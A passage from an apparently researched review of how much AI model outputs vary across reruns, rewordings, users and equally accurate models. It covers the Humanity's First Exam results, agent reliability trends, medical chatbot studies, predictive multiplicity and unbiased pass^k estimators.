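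A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software may divide up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which slightly changes the rounding. The most likely token usually stays the same. But when two tokens are almost tied, the change in rounding can affect which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice. The same question can therefore get a different answer depending on how many other people are using the system.

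Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a post by a company that sells code-editing models, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. All the outputs matched when the calculations were designed to give the same result for any batch size, which added about 34% overhead. These figures count different texts, many of which may contain the same answer, so they don't measure how often a right answer becomes a wrong one.

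Server load probably also affected the rewording results. Faghih and colleagues always chose the most likely token so that only the rewording would change the answers. But they ran the GPT models on OpenAI's servers, where some answers would probably have changed even with the same wording. Running the original questions again would show how many.

Over longer periods, a provider may also change the model itself. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran the same small set of tests every day in the second half of August 2026, and the top three models often swapped places.

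### Variation that comes from grading

Some of the apparent variation may come from how researchers grade the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) raises this possibility for prompt sensitivity, which is how much results change with a prompt's wording or layout. Suppose a grading program accepts only the letter B. It will mark "The answer is (B)" as wrong, so a new prompt that changes only how the model presents its answer can change its score. This could explain some extreme results. Faghih and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues in which trivial formatting changes moved accuracy by up to 76 points, a shift that seems too large to reflect a real change in the model's ability.

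ReasonBENCH partly tests this objection. Potamitis and colleagues improved the prompts and the answer-extraction software, and the simplest strategy's average score rose from 0.106 to 0.313, so bad extraction had hidden many correct answers. But the confidence intervals, which reflect the spread between runs, did not narrow, and for most strategies they widened somewhat. Grading problems had therefore lowered the scores without causing most of the variation between runs. This is weaker evidence about rewording, because a new wording can change an answer's format more than a second run would.

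Faghih and colleagues treated equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer, which a simple matching program would not do. For the factual questions, they accepted a label only if at least three of four grading models agreed on it, since automated graders can disagree. Their results for GPT-4.1 are therefore unlikely to be mostly a grading artifact.

Lunardi and colleagues' results are more open to the objection because the researchers took the model's most likely token as its answer, without letting it reason first. However, when they had models reason through each question five times and put the answers to a vote, consistency fell by about 7%.

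### Putting the figures on one scale

The share of questions with any conflicting answers depends heavily on how many wordings a researcher tries. Suppose a model has an independent 5% chance of error on each wording of every question. Trying two wordings would produce conflicting results 9.5% of the time, while trying nine would do so 37% of the time. The chance that two attempts differ is therefore a fairer basis for comparison.

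For rewordings, this chance ranges from 3% to 14% across GPT-4.1's four benchmarks, and it reaches 23% for the smallest model on GSM8K. For repeated runs of the same prompt, the Scrum results imply a chance from well under 1% to about 7%, and it reaches about 26% for the agents in Li and colleagues' business tasks. No study here compares rewording and rerunning on the same questions with the same recent model, so it is unclear how much variation rewording adds beyond that from rerunning.

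GPT-4.1's results vary less in mathematics than in factual recall, and much of this difference may come from how hard the questions are for the model. A model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary. GPT-3.5 averaged only 43% on MATH-500, and two wordings of a question got different labels 13% of the time. That is close to GPT-4.1's 14% on SimpleQA, where it averaged 37%.

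## Whether variation shrinks as models improve

If a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary, better models might make separate measures of consistency unnecessary. Rabanser and colleagues, who measure the reliability of AI agents, discuss the objection to their work that a model with 100% accuracy is automatically consistent, so researchers could just wait for accuracy to rise.

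### The limit that accuracy puts on variation

The objection has a simple mathematical core. The between-case and within-case variance of a right-or-wrong score with mean $m$ add up to $m(1-m)$. Neither can be negative, so

$$\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)\le m(1-m).$$

The right side falls to zero as $m$ approaches 1, so the within-case variance must also fall to zero. The chance that two runs on the same case disagree is twice the within-case variance, so on average it can't exceed $2m(1-m)$.

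| Accuracy on one attempt | Most often that two runs can disagree | Chance that 16 independent attempts all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | almost 0 |
| 50% | 50% | almost 0 |
| 80% | 32% | 3% |
| 90% | 18% | 19% |
| 97% | 6% | 61% |
| 99% | 2% | 85% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 98% |

The limit on variation is highest when the average score is 50%. A model that improves from 20% to 50% on a hard test can therefore vary more than before, and only gains beyond 50% lower the limit.

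The bound applies only to right-or-wrong scores, so it does not limit how much clinical risk estimates can vary. The ovarian tumor models ranked patients well on average but often gave the same woman very different risk estimates.

The last column of the table shows why high accuracy is less reassuring when someone relies on many attempts. At 97% accuracy per attempt, 16 independent attempts all succeed only 61% of the time. Raising that chance to 95% requires about 99.7% accuracy. Rojas (2026) warns in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compound. If errors are independent and no one corrects them, a model with 96% accuracy per step would fail more than half the time once tasks reach 17 steps, and a model with 98% accuracy would do so at 35 steps.

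Halving a model's error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps it can complete with the same chance of success. If users then give it tasks twice as long, about as many will fail as before.

But multiplying probabilities assumes that a model is like system A, equally likely to fail on every case. If it is like system B and always fails on the same 3% of cases, there is a 97% chance that all 16 attempts at a randomly chosen case succeed.

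### Humanity's First Exam

On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that measures success over repeated attempts. The paper tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

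The questions come in 136 families, each with a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Every model answered each question six times, without web search or the ability to run code.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. They scored 100% on *family pass@4*, which measures whether a model solves a family at least once. On the stricter *family pass^4*, they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

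To compare these scores with what independent errors would give, we need to know how many attempts family pass^4 covers. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, gives the number as 16: four attempts at each of the four questions. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), a Swedish news report, also refers to 16 correct answers in a row.

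The scores rule out the most obvious alternative, one attempt at each question. With one attempt at each of a family's four questions, a model with 96% accuracy would average 0.16 errors per family, so it would fail at most 16% of families and score at least 84%. If the 96% was rounded up from 95.5%, the minimum would still be 82%. One of the top five scored 80.5%, so the measure must cover more than four attempts per family.

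If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 attempts right in 61% of families, but the top five models averaged 85.8%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had 97.8% accuracy and would have scored 70% with independent errors, but it scored 92.4%. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families. It averaged 0.35 errors per 16 attempts and failed 7.6% of families, so failed families had between four and five errors on average, compared with 1.2 if errors were independent.

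GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore more like system B than system A. However, family pass^4 doesn't show whether one variation in a family fails repeatedly or several fail occasionally.

The better models also had smaller gaps between what they could do once (family pass@4) and what they could do every time (family pass^4). The gap ranged from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 points. The weakest model solved at least 98.5% of families once, but only 18.6% every time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on family pass^4 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%. With 136 families, the standard error of a score near 80% can be as large as 3.4 points, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

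### Failures in reading pictures

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas, 31% of all wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% from miscounting objects. The exam's content partly explains this, since 316 of the 544 questions include a picture. But the figures also imply that a question with a picture produced, on average, about twice as many errors as a text question, or more.

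Letting a model reason longer before answering helped much less with these visual errors than with text and symbolic tasks. A likely explanation is that a model that sees three mugs where there are four starts from the wrong count, however long it reasons. Better reasoning could therefore make models much more consistent on text questions without fixing many of their visual errors.

### Questions chosen because a model had failed them

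To build the exam, Kelly and colleagues collected social media posts about elementary AI mistakes and used them to identify skills to test. They then wrote new seed questions and tried them on five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They kept a seed only if at least one model got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the exam doesn't measure how often models fail on simple questions in general. A seed also had to be easy to explain and easy for a person to solve, and a failure had to look absurd for a model that can do advanced mathematics.

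This selection can change the results a great deal. Suppose nine tenths of simple questions never cause any model to fail, and the filter removes all of them. The error rate on the remaining questions would then be ten times the rate on all simple questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2% error rate would correspond to 0.22% on all simple questions, and 16 independent attempts would all succeed 97% of the time. The real proportion could be higher or lower than nine tenths.

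The filter also keeps some questions that models rarely miss. Together, the five panel models attempted each candidate question 20 times, so a question with a 1% chance of failure on each attempt would have an 18% chance of passing the filter. A later model may do better on such a question only because the earlier failure was bad luck, so comparing the panel models with their successors on these questions would exaggerate how much models have improved.

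None of this accounts for the difference between one attempt and 16 attempts at the same questions, but people would probably show a difference too. In the final set, at least three of four human raters had answered each seed correctly, and Faisal gives their average accuracy on a single attempt as 90.8%, which is lower than the top five models' accuracy. A person with 90.8% accuracy would have a 21% chance of answering a question correctly all 16 times if their errors were independent. Human errors are probably concentrated in certain questions as well, so the real chance would be higher.

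### Two years of AI agents

Humanity's First Exam compares models at one point in time, but Rabanser and colleagues looked for a trend over time. They tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The models worked as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The other benchmark was the airline part of τ-bench. An earlier study had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

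Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero if the model allowed it. The researchers also had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways, made some of the agents' tools fail, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

They grouped twelve measures into four dimensions:

- *Consistency* is whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
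- *Robustness* is whether it performs as well when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the instructions.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- *Safety* is how often it breaks rules and how much harm this causes.

Rabanser and colleagues average the first three into an overall reliability score, leaving out safety because an average could hide rare but catastrophic failures. Over the two years, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose considerably.

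Some dimensions improved more than others. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. An agent's confidence on GAIA is therefore still a poor guide to which results a user should check.

Most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well. They differed more in how well they handled reworded instructions, and the latest models generally showed only modest gains. Recent models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench than earlier ones, and the most common violation there was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

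Outcome consistency, meaning whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task, remained low across the models. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways, which makes their results vary more. Models that reason before acting were generally more reliable than those that don't, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

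### What the consistency score measures

For a task on which an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p_t$ of its runs, the outcome consistency is $(2\hat p_t-1)^2$, and the agent's score is the average over tasks. The score for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical requests gets only 0.04. Since

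$$(2\hat p_t-1)^2=1-4\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t),$$

this is another way to express the within-case variance. Five runs per task make an agent look somewhat more consistent than it is.

Rabanser and colleagues corrected this measure before publication, after four readers spotted a mistake in an earlier preprint's formula. The corrected formula divides each task's variance by 0.25, the largest variance a right-or-wrong score can have. An appendix still describes the divisor as the largest variance possible at a given accuracy, which would be a different measure.

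The difference matters for comparing small and large models. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but the variance bound implies that an agent with accuracy $m$ has a consistency score of at least $(2m-1)^2$. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time scores at least 0.64, while one that succeeds half the time can score as low as 0. Some of the smaller models may be consistent mainly because they reliably fail. A fairer comparison would use models with similar accuracy, or only tasks that both models can sometimes solve.

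The measure of robustness to rewording has a different weakness. It divides accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals and counts any ratio above 1 as 1, so gains on some tasks can offset losses on others. By this measure, GPT-4.1 would score 0.98 on the SimpleQA questions discussed earlier, even though two wordings of a question got different labels 14% of the time. A modest gain in robustness therefore shows that rewording lowers average accuracy by less, but it shows little about individual tasks.

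Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They used only two benchmarks and connected the models to tools in only one way for each. Language models judged the safety violations. Other researchers might reasonably choose different measures. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Also, 26 tasks are too few to show small changes, since the standard error of a consistency score could be as large as 0.1.

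### Is consistency redundant?

In reply to the redundancy objection, Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would bring perfect consistency, but call this "correct at the limit but practically vacuous". Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Developers also can't tell from accuracy alone whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. If it does, they can investigate those tasks.

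GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had nearly equal success rates on Li and colleagues' business tasks, but their published standard errors imply consistency scores of about 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.51 for Kimi-K3. At that level of accuracy, consistency scores clearly add information that success rates don't provide.

On easier tasks, the bound begins to matter well before accuracy is perfect, so "practically vacuous" is too strong. For a user who needs one answer to one easy question from a model with 97% accuracy, measuring consistency further may add little. Consistency still matters to a company that runs the same task thousands of times, because a 3% failure rate could mean that a few customers are always turned away or that every customer faces a small risk.

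### Which kinds of variation have fallen

Run-to-run variation can fall sharply once a model can solve most cases. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, on finding the root causes of faults, with several methods and three attempts per case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, but the share solved on some attempts and not others fell from 32–36% for Luna to 7–8% for Sol. When three attempts give mixed results, two of the three pairs disagree, so the chance that two attempts at the same case differ fell from more than 20% to about 5%.

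This result and the low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found can both be right, although they seem to conflict. A stronger model improved on Luna mostly by reliably solving tasks that Luna solved only sometimes. On a harder benchmark such as GAIA, a stronger model may instead begin to solve tasks that weaker models always failed. If the probability of success on such a task rises gradually from 0 to 1, it passes through values near 0.5, where results vary most. Better models could therefore become more consistent on old tasks but remain erratic on the hardest tasks they can solve.

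The pattern is similarly uneven for language models that grade other models' answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), stronger graders' judgments varied less when the prompt changed, but switching to a larger or newer grader did not improve every aspect of reliability.

Variation between runs has fallen most clearly on tasks that models can already do, and sensitivity to wording has fallen modestly. Agents' confidence has become better calibrated, but on open-ended tasks it is no better a guide to which attempts have failed. Even the best models still misread pictures often enough to fail on some repeated attempts, and longer reasoning does little to prevent these errors.

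## Different users and equally accurate models that disagree

In Google DeepMind's test, Humanity's First Exam, every model gets the complete question, but people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms often leave things out, and they decide for themselves what to do with the answer. A model's average score can therefore be a poor guide to how much it helps a particular person.

### Medical advice with and without the patient

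Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from the common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right response to each, using a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Participants imagined having the symptoms, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and used a language model to play the patient.

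| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models with simulated patients | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without an assigned chatbot did about as well at choosing a response as people with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Information was lost both when users described symptoms and when they chose from the models' suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users had left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and users' final lists were only slightly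 more accurate. At most about half of the people whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition included one in their answer.

Chance also affected the advice users got. Two users sent very similar messages describing a brain bleed. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients, the usual substitutes for human testing, predicted these failures. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while under 20% of its users succeeded on the matching scenario. The simulated patients varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right response either in all ten trials or in none. Benchmarks such as τ-bench, where a language model plays the customer, may miss differences between users for the same reason.

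The participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at getting people to describe their symptoms, but a higher exam score wouldn't show whether they are.

### How a patient writes

Users who report the same symptoms can get different advice because of how they write. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, took 61 cancer patients' questions, with case summaries written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They made nine altered versions of each. Some versions changed or removed the patient's gender, and some made the language more hesitant or more dramatic. Others added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, or put the text in all lower or upper case. Four models, including GPT-4, answered each version three times.

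The researchers also measured how much the answers to the original messages changed from run to run, and subtracted this to isolate the effect of altering the message. The rewording studies discussed earlier could not separate the two. On average, altering the message changed advice about whether to manage the problem at home about 7 percentage points more often than rerunning the original did. For dramatic language, the difference was 13 points. Cases in which the change wrongly steered a patient towards managing at home rose by about 4 points.

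Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, which can happen when new mistakes offset corrected ones. Suppose a rewrite changes a model's advice to staying at home for ten more patients in a hundred. If five of them need a doctor and five don't, the model makes five new mistakes and corrects five old ones. Its accuracy is the same, but five more patients who need a doctor are advised to stay at home.

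After the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. Their advice on whether to manage at home sometimes varied more for men, but they more often wrongly told women to look after themselves. In simulated conversations about 1,333 other cases, diagnostic accuracy did fall, by 5 to 9 points for every type of change tested.

Gourabathina and colleagues see the results as a sign of general brittleness and don't claim that any particular style reliably makes the advice worse. Their interpretation fits the finding that capital letters made diagnosis worse by about as much as a change of gender did. A small language model wrote the hesitant and dramatic versions and also classified the answers. Real anxious patients may write differently and report different symptoms.

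### Same accuracy, different mistakes

Even if every user wrote perfectly, the result could depend on which model an organization happened to choose. Suppose a bank has two models that are each right about 90 of the same 100 loan applicants. If both are wrong about the same ten people, they agree about everyone. They disagree only where at least one is wrong, so they can disagree about at most 20 people, which happens when their errors don't overlap. If their errors are independent, they should disagree about $2\times0.9\times0.1$, or 18%, of applicants on average.

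Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, introduced two measures of this disagreement. Start with a baseline model and the set $S$ of all models of the same type whose error rate is at most slightly higher, by a chosen tolerance. Let $D_i(h)$ be 1 if model $h$ gives person $i$ a different decision from the baseline, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{ambiguity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h\in S}D_i(h),\qquad \text{discrepancy}=\max_{h\in S}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(h).$$

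*Ambiguity* is the share of people whose decision at least one competing model would change. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of decisions that would change if one competing model replaced the baseline. In a small example from the paper, four models are each wrong about a different one of four groups of 25 people, so all four are 75% accurate. Any two models disagree about 50 people, so discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity is 100% because everyone's decision depends on the choice of model.

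Marx and colleagues then looked at records of US defendants from an investigation of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. When they allowed models one percentage point more error than the baseline, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity was 44%. The baseline was wrong about a third of the time, so discrepancy could have been as high as 66% under their general bound. In a related dataset on violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants.

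An ambiguity of 44% sounds worse than it is, because a person counts as ambiguous if just one model out of an enormous number disagrees. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 ordinary regressions instead of searching for the worst case, ambiguity fell to 10% and discrepancy to 7%. They warn that this method can miss conflicts. But a defendant who wants to know whether her result was a fluke needs the share of reasonable models that disagree with it, which is closer to the decision uncertainty used for clinical risk models. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) also concludes that multiplicity may be much less severe than worst-case figures suggest, because many distinct models can still make mostly the same predictions.

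It is less clear whether better models disagree less. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, argue that flexible models can be more accurate but disagree more, because small choices in training affect them more. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of 1,500 medical models, found that larger models disagreed less when the extra size improved their accuracy. Both are possible because accuracy sets only an upper limit on disagreement. Two simple models with 75% accuracy could disagree on up to half of all cases, or on none if they make identical mistakes. Two complex models with 92% accuracy could disagree on up to 16%, so they might disagree more or less than the simple pair.

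Language models with similar scores also give different answers to the same questions. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared models on two difficult multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Pairs of models that both scored above 60% chose different answers on 16% to 38% of the questions in MMLU-Pro and 17% to 32% of those in GPQA. Some of this disagreement comes from differences in ability, since a model that scores 80% must disagree with one that scores 65% on at least 15% of the questions.

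Some disagreement also comes from questions without a clear answer. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 language models labeled texts that people had also labeled. The models disagreed with one another much more on texts where the human annotators had also disagreed. The models' average agreement with a human annotator was about 0.89 on texts where two other people agreed and 0.66 where they didn't.

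### What an update can break

An update that raises a model's average accuracy can still make the model worse for some users. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. The new version still fails on 8 cases in 100, and the old version may have handled all 8 correctly. In that case, the update fixed 10 cases and broke 8. The average shows only the net gain of 2, but a customer whose work depends on the 8 broken cases has a worse product.

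Retraining a model can change individual predictions a great deal with little effect on overall performance. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models to predict which applicants a selective US university would admit. They used the same method for both but trained one on a single year of applications and the other on that year plus the one before. The extra year raised the AUROC by only about 0.01. Yet when they converted the predictions to scores from 1 to 10, 73.2% of 19,545 new applicants got different scores from the two models. The average difference was about one and a half points.

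A company can look for cases that a new version breaks by running the old and new versions on the same questions, but a single run of each will overstate how many broke. If both versions have a 90% chance of success on every case, about 9% of cases will succeed with the old version and fail with the new one by chance.

### Is an arbitrary decision unfair?

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to someone whom an equally accurate model would have approved. Black and colleagues ask what could justify holding her to the first model's decision. The bank can't appeal to accuracy, because the other model is just as accurate. Lee and colleagues cite Cooper and colleagues (2024) for a similar argument that such decisions are hard to justify on their merits. Showing that either model is better for the bank on average than no model doesn't explain why this applicant should be refused.

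Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, reply that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. An algorithm follows rules, so its decisions are not arbitrary in the sense of following no rule. A more plausible complaint is that the algorithm serves the lender's own goals badly, for example by turning away people who would have repaid. But in Creel and Hellman's view, a borrower has no right to have the lender pursue its profits efficiently. They make exceptions, such as when an employer has announced its hiring criteria and applicants have relied on them. Rejecting people because of their race is also wrong, but for reasons unrelated to arbitrariness.

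This argument is more convincing for a bank than for a court. A defendant can reasonably expect a judge to have a good reason for keeping her in jail, whether or not the judge has promised anything. Black and colleagues note that many legal scholars want protections against arbitrary algorithms, modeled on due process, even when only one institution uses an algorithm.

Creel and Hellman argue that the moral problem begins when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data. Every employer or lender may then turn down someone the algorithm misjudges, even if the algorithm treats men and women, or racial groups, equally by the usual measures. Creel and Hellman recommend making decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness to them.

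### Varied mistakes and fairer models

Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of qualified applicants. If they all use the same model, one qualified applicant in ten can't get a loan from any of them. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse the same qualified applicant is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. The total number of wrongful refusals is the same in both cases. Applicants benefit from varied errors for the same reason that a programmer who can check each attempt prefers system A to system B.

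The benefit depends on being able to try again. About 65% of qualified applicants would be wrongly refused by at least one of the ten varied lenders, but a refusal matters little if another lender approves them. A patient with a tumor may go to only one hospital, and a wrong decision there can do permanent harm. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* likewise acknowledges that disagreement between models can prevent systematic exclusion, but describes it as a serious risk in medicine.

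Black and colleagues suggest that multiplicity could protect people from being refused everywhere, since firms that each pursue accuracy may still end up with different models. For language models, this protection may be weak. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper puts the typical correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the correlation between models is unavoidable, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecast wrong. But if models from three companies make mostly the same mistakes, spreading decisions among them would help much less than the calculation for ten independent lenders implies.

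Multiplicity also often lets a developer choose a fairer model without losing accuracy. Black and colleagues cite research that found such models in criminal justice, housing and education. They argue that, in the US, a lender may therefore be liable for a model that disadvantages a protected group if another model would serve the business equally well with less disparity. Black, Koepke and colleagues, in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, go further and argue that companies in housing, employment and credit should have a duty to search for fairer models. Without such a search, a developer who looks only at accuracy could pick one of the least fair models available.

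This is a good answer to complaints about groups, but it doesn't fully answer the person who was refused. When Marx and colleagues used fairness between racial groups to choose among the COMPAS models, 102 were still practically tied, so the refused person can ask why the court didn't use one of the other 101.

### When a person makes the decision

This matters most when a model's output is the decision. If a person reviews each case, two models that disagree may still lead to the same result. Lee and colleagues tested this on the 19,545 real applications. For each applicant, they randomly chose which of the two models' scores to show the admissions officers, who also read the essays and recommendation letters.

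Among the 14,305 applicants with conflicting scores, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0% of those whose officers saw the lower one. The difference could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model had little effect, and rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But because only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, a one-point increase would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter, and the data are compatible with an effect of that size.

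The officers may have ignored the scores or given them sensible but limited weight, and the experiment can't show which. If they ignored the scores, they protected applicants from arbitrary differences between models only by not using the model. The university also presented the scores as a rough guide and never used them as a cutoff. If a bank automatically refused everyone below a certain score, its choice of model would decide the outcome for every customer whom the models placed on different sides of that cutoff.

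Reviewers can also introduce unfairness. Lee and colleagues describe research on a bail reform in Kentucky, where judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher conditions more often on Black defendants than on similar white ones. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, child-welfare workers who used their own judgment reduced the racial gap in investigations from 20% to 9%. In Bean and colleagues' study, only the patient reviewed the chatbot's advice, and patients usually couldn't tell which suggestions were right.

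An organization that can't review every case could send people only the ones on which its models disagree. With two models that are each 90% accurate on yes-or-no decisions and make independent errors, reviewers would get 18% of the cases. When the models agreed, they would be right 98.8% of the time. The medical study of 1,500 models found that combining models and withholding a prediction when they conflict improved accuracy. But the share of predictions withheld depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that if a single dissenting model is enough to withhold a prediction, the share withheld equals the ambiguity, which for the COMPAS data would be 44%.

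Agreement is much less reassuring if the models make the same errors. Two models that are wrong about the same 10% of cases never disagree, so reviewers would see none of the mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found something close to this when it compared Jev, a model built for grading, with general-purpose language models, which repeated nearly all of Jev's high-confidence errors.

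## How to measure variation on individual cases

Comparing models will not reveal every case on which a system fails, because models can make the same mistakes. An evaluator who knows the right answers can find more of these failures by running the system several times on each case and counting its successes. The counts must be interpreted carefully, because few evaluators have the budget for many runs per case and some of the obvious formulas give biased estimates.

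### Estimating pass^k and pass@k

Suppose a system makes $n$ independent runs on one case and succeeds on $c$ of them. Yao and colleagues estimate the chance that $k$ runs would all succeed, and the chance that at least one would, as

$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad \text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$. With eight runs, six successes and $k=4$, there are 70 ways to choose four runs, and 15 of them contain only successes. The estimate of pass^4 is therefore 15/70, or 0.214. The estimate of pass@4 is 1, because only two runs failed and any four must include a success. Both formulas need at least $k$ runs.

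These estimates are *unbiased*, meaning they would equal the true values on average if the evaluator repeated the set of eight runs many times. Any given four runs all succeed with probability $p^4$, so the share of groups of four in which every run succeeds also averages $p^4$.

A common shortcut is to raise 6/8 to the fourth power, which gives 0.316. This is equivalent to drawing four runs with replacement, so the same successful run can count more than once. The table compares the two methods for a case with a true success probability of 0.75 and therefore a true pass^4 of $0.75^4$, or 0.316.

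| Successes in 8 runs | Chance of this result | Unbiased estimate | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 27% | 0.500 | 0.586 |
| 6 | 31% | 0.214 | 0.316 |
| 5 | 21% | 0.071 | 0.153 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.014 | 0.063 |
| 3 or fewer | 3% | 0 | 0.020 or less |
| Average | | 0.316 | 0.393 |

The shortcut is exactly right when there are six successes, but it is too high on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that the shortcut always overestimates pass^k on average when $k$ is more than 1, unless success is certain or impossible. It underestimates pass@k on average. On a single case, the choice between the shortcut and the unbiased estimate hardly matters, since both are typically off by about 0.28. Over 200 such cases, the random errors mostly cancel, and the average of the unbiased estimates has a standard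 error of 0.02. The shortcut's average would still be about 0.08 too high.

Researchers use both versions, and Li and colleagues give formulas for each. *CARM* (2026), a paper on training language models, states that it resamples 16 answers with replacement to estimate how often $k$ answers would all be right. Under that method, a problem with 15 right answers out of 16 scores $(15/16)^{16}$, or 0.36, at $k=16$. The unbiased estimate is 0 because one of the 16 answers was wrong.

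An evaluator should apply either formula to each case and then average the results. Raising the average score to a power treats every system like system A, which is equally likely to fail on every case. For system B, which always succeeds on 80% of the cases, that gives a pass^8 of 0.17 instead of 0.80.

Counting pairs of runs gives the other quantities. Among $n$ runs with $c$ successes, the share of pairs with different results is

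$$\frac{2c(n-c)}{n(n-1)}.$$

If a case has six successes in eight runs, 43% of the possible pairs of runs have different outcomes. Half of the average of this percentage over all cases is an unbiased estimate of the within-case variance. The between-case variance is estimated by subtracting the within-case variance divided by $n$, the number of runs per case, from the variance of the observed success rates. This corrects for the extra variance that comes from having few runs. For Li and colleagues' business tasks, the correction lowers the between-task share of variance from about half to 47% for Kimi-K3 and barely changes GPT-6 Astra's 85%.

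### Correcting the consistency score

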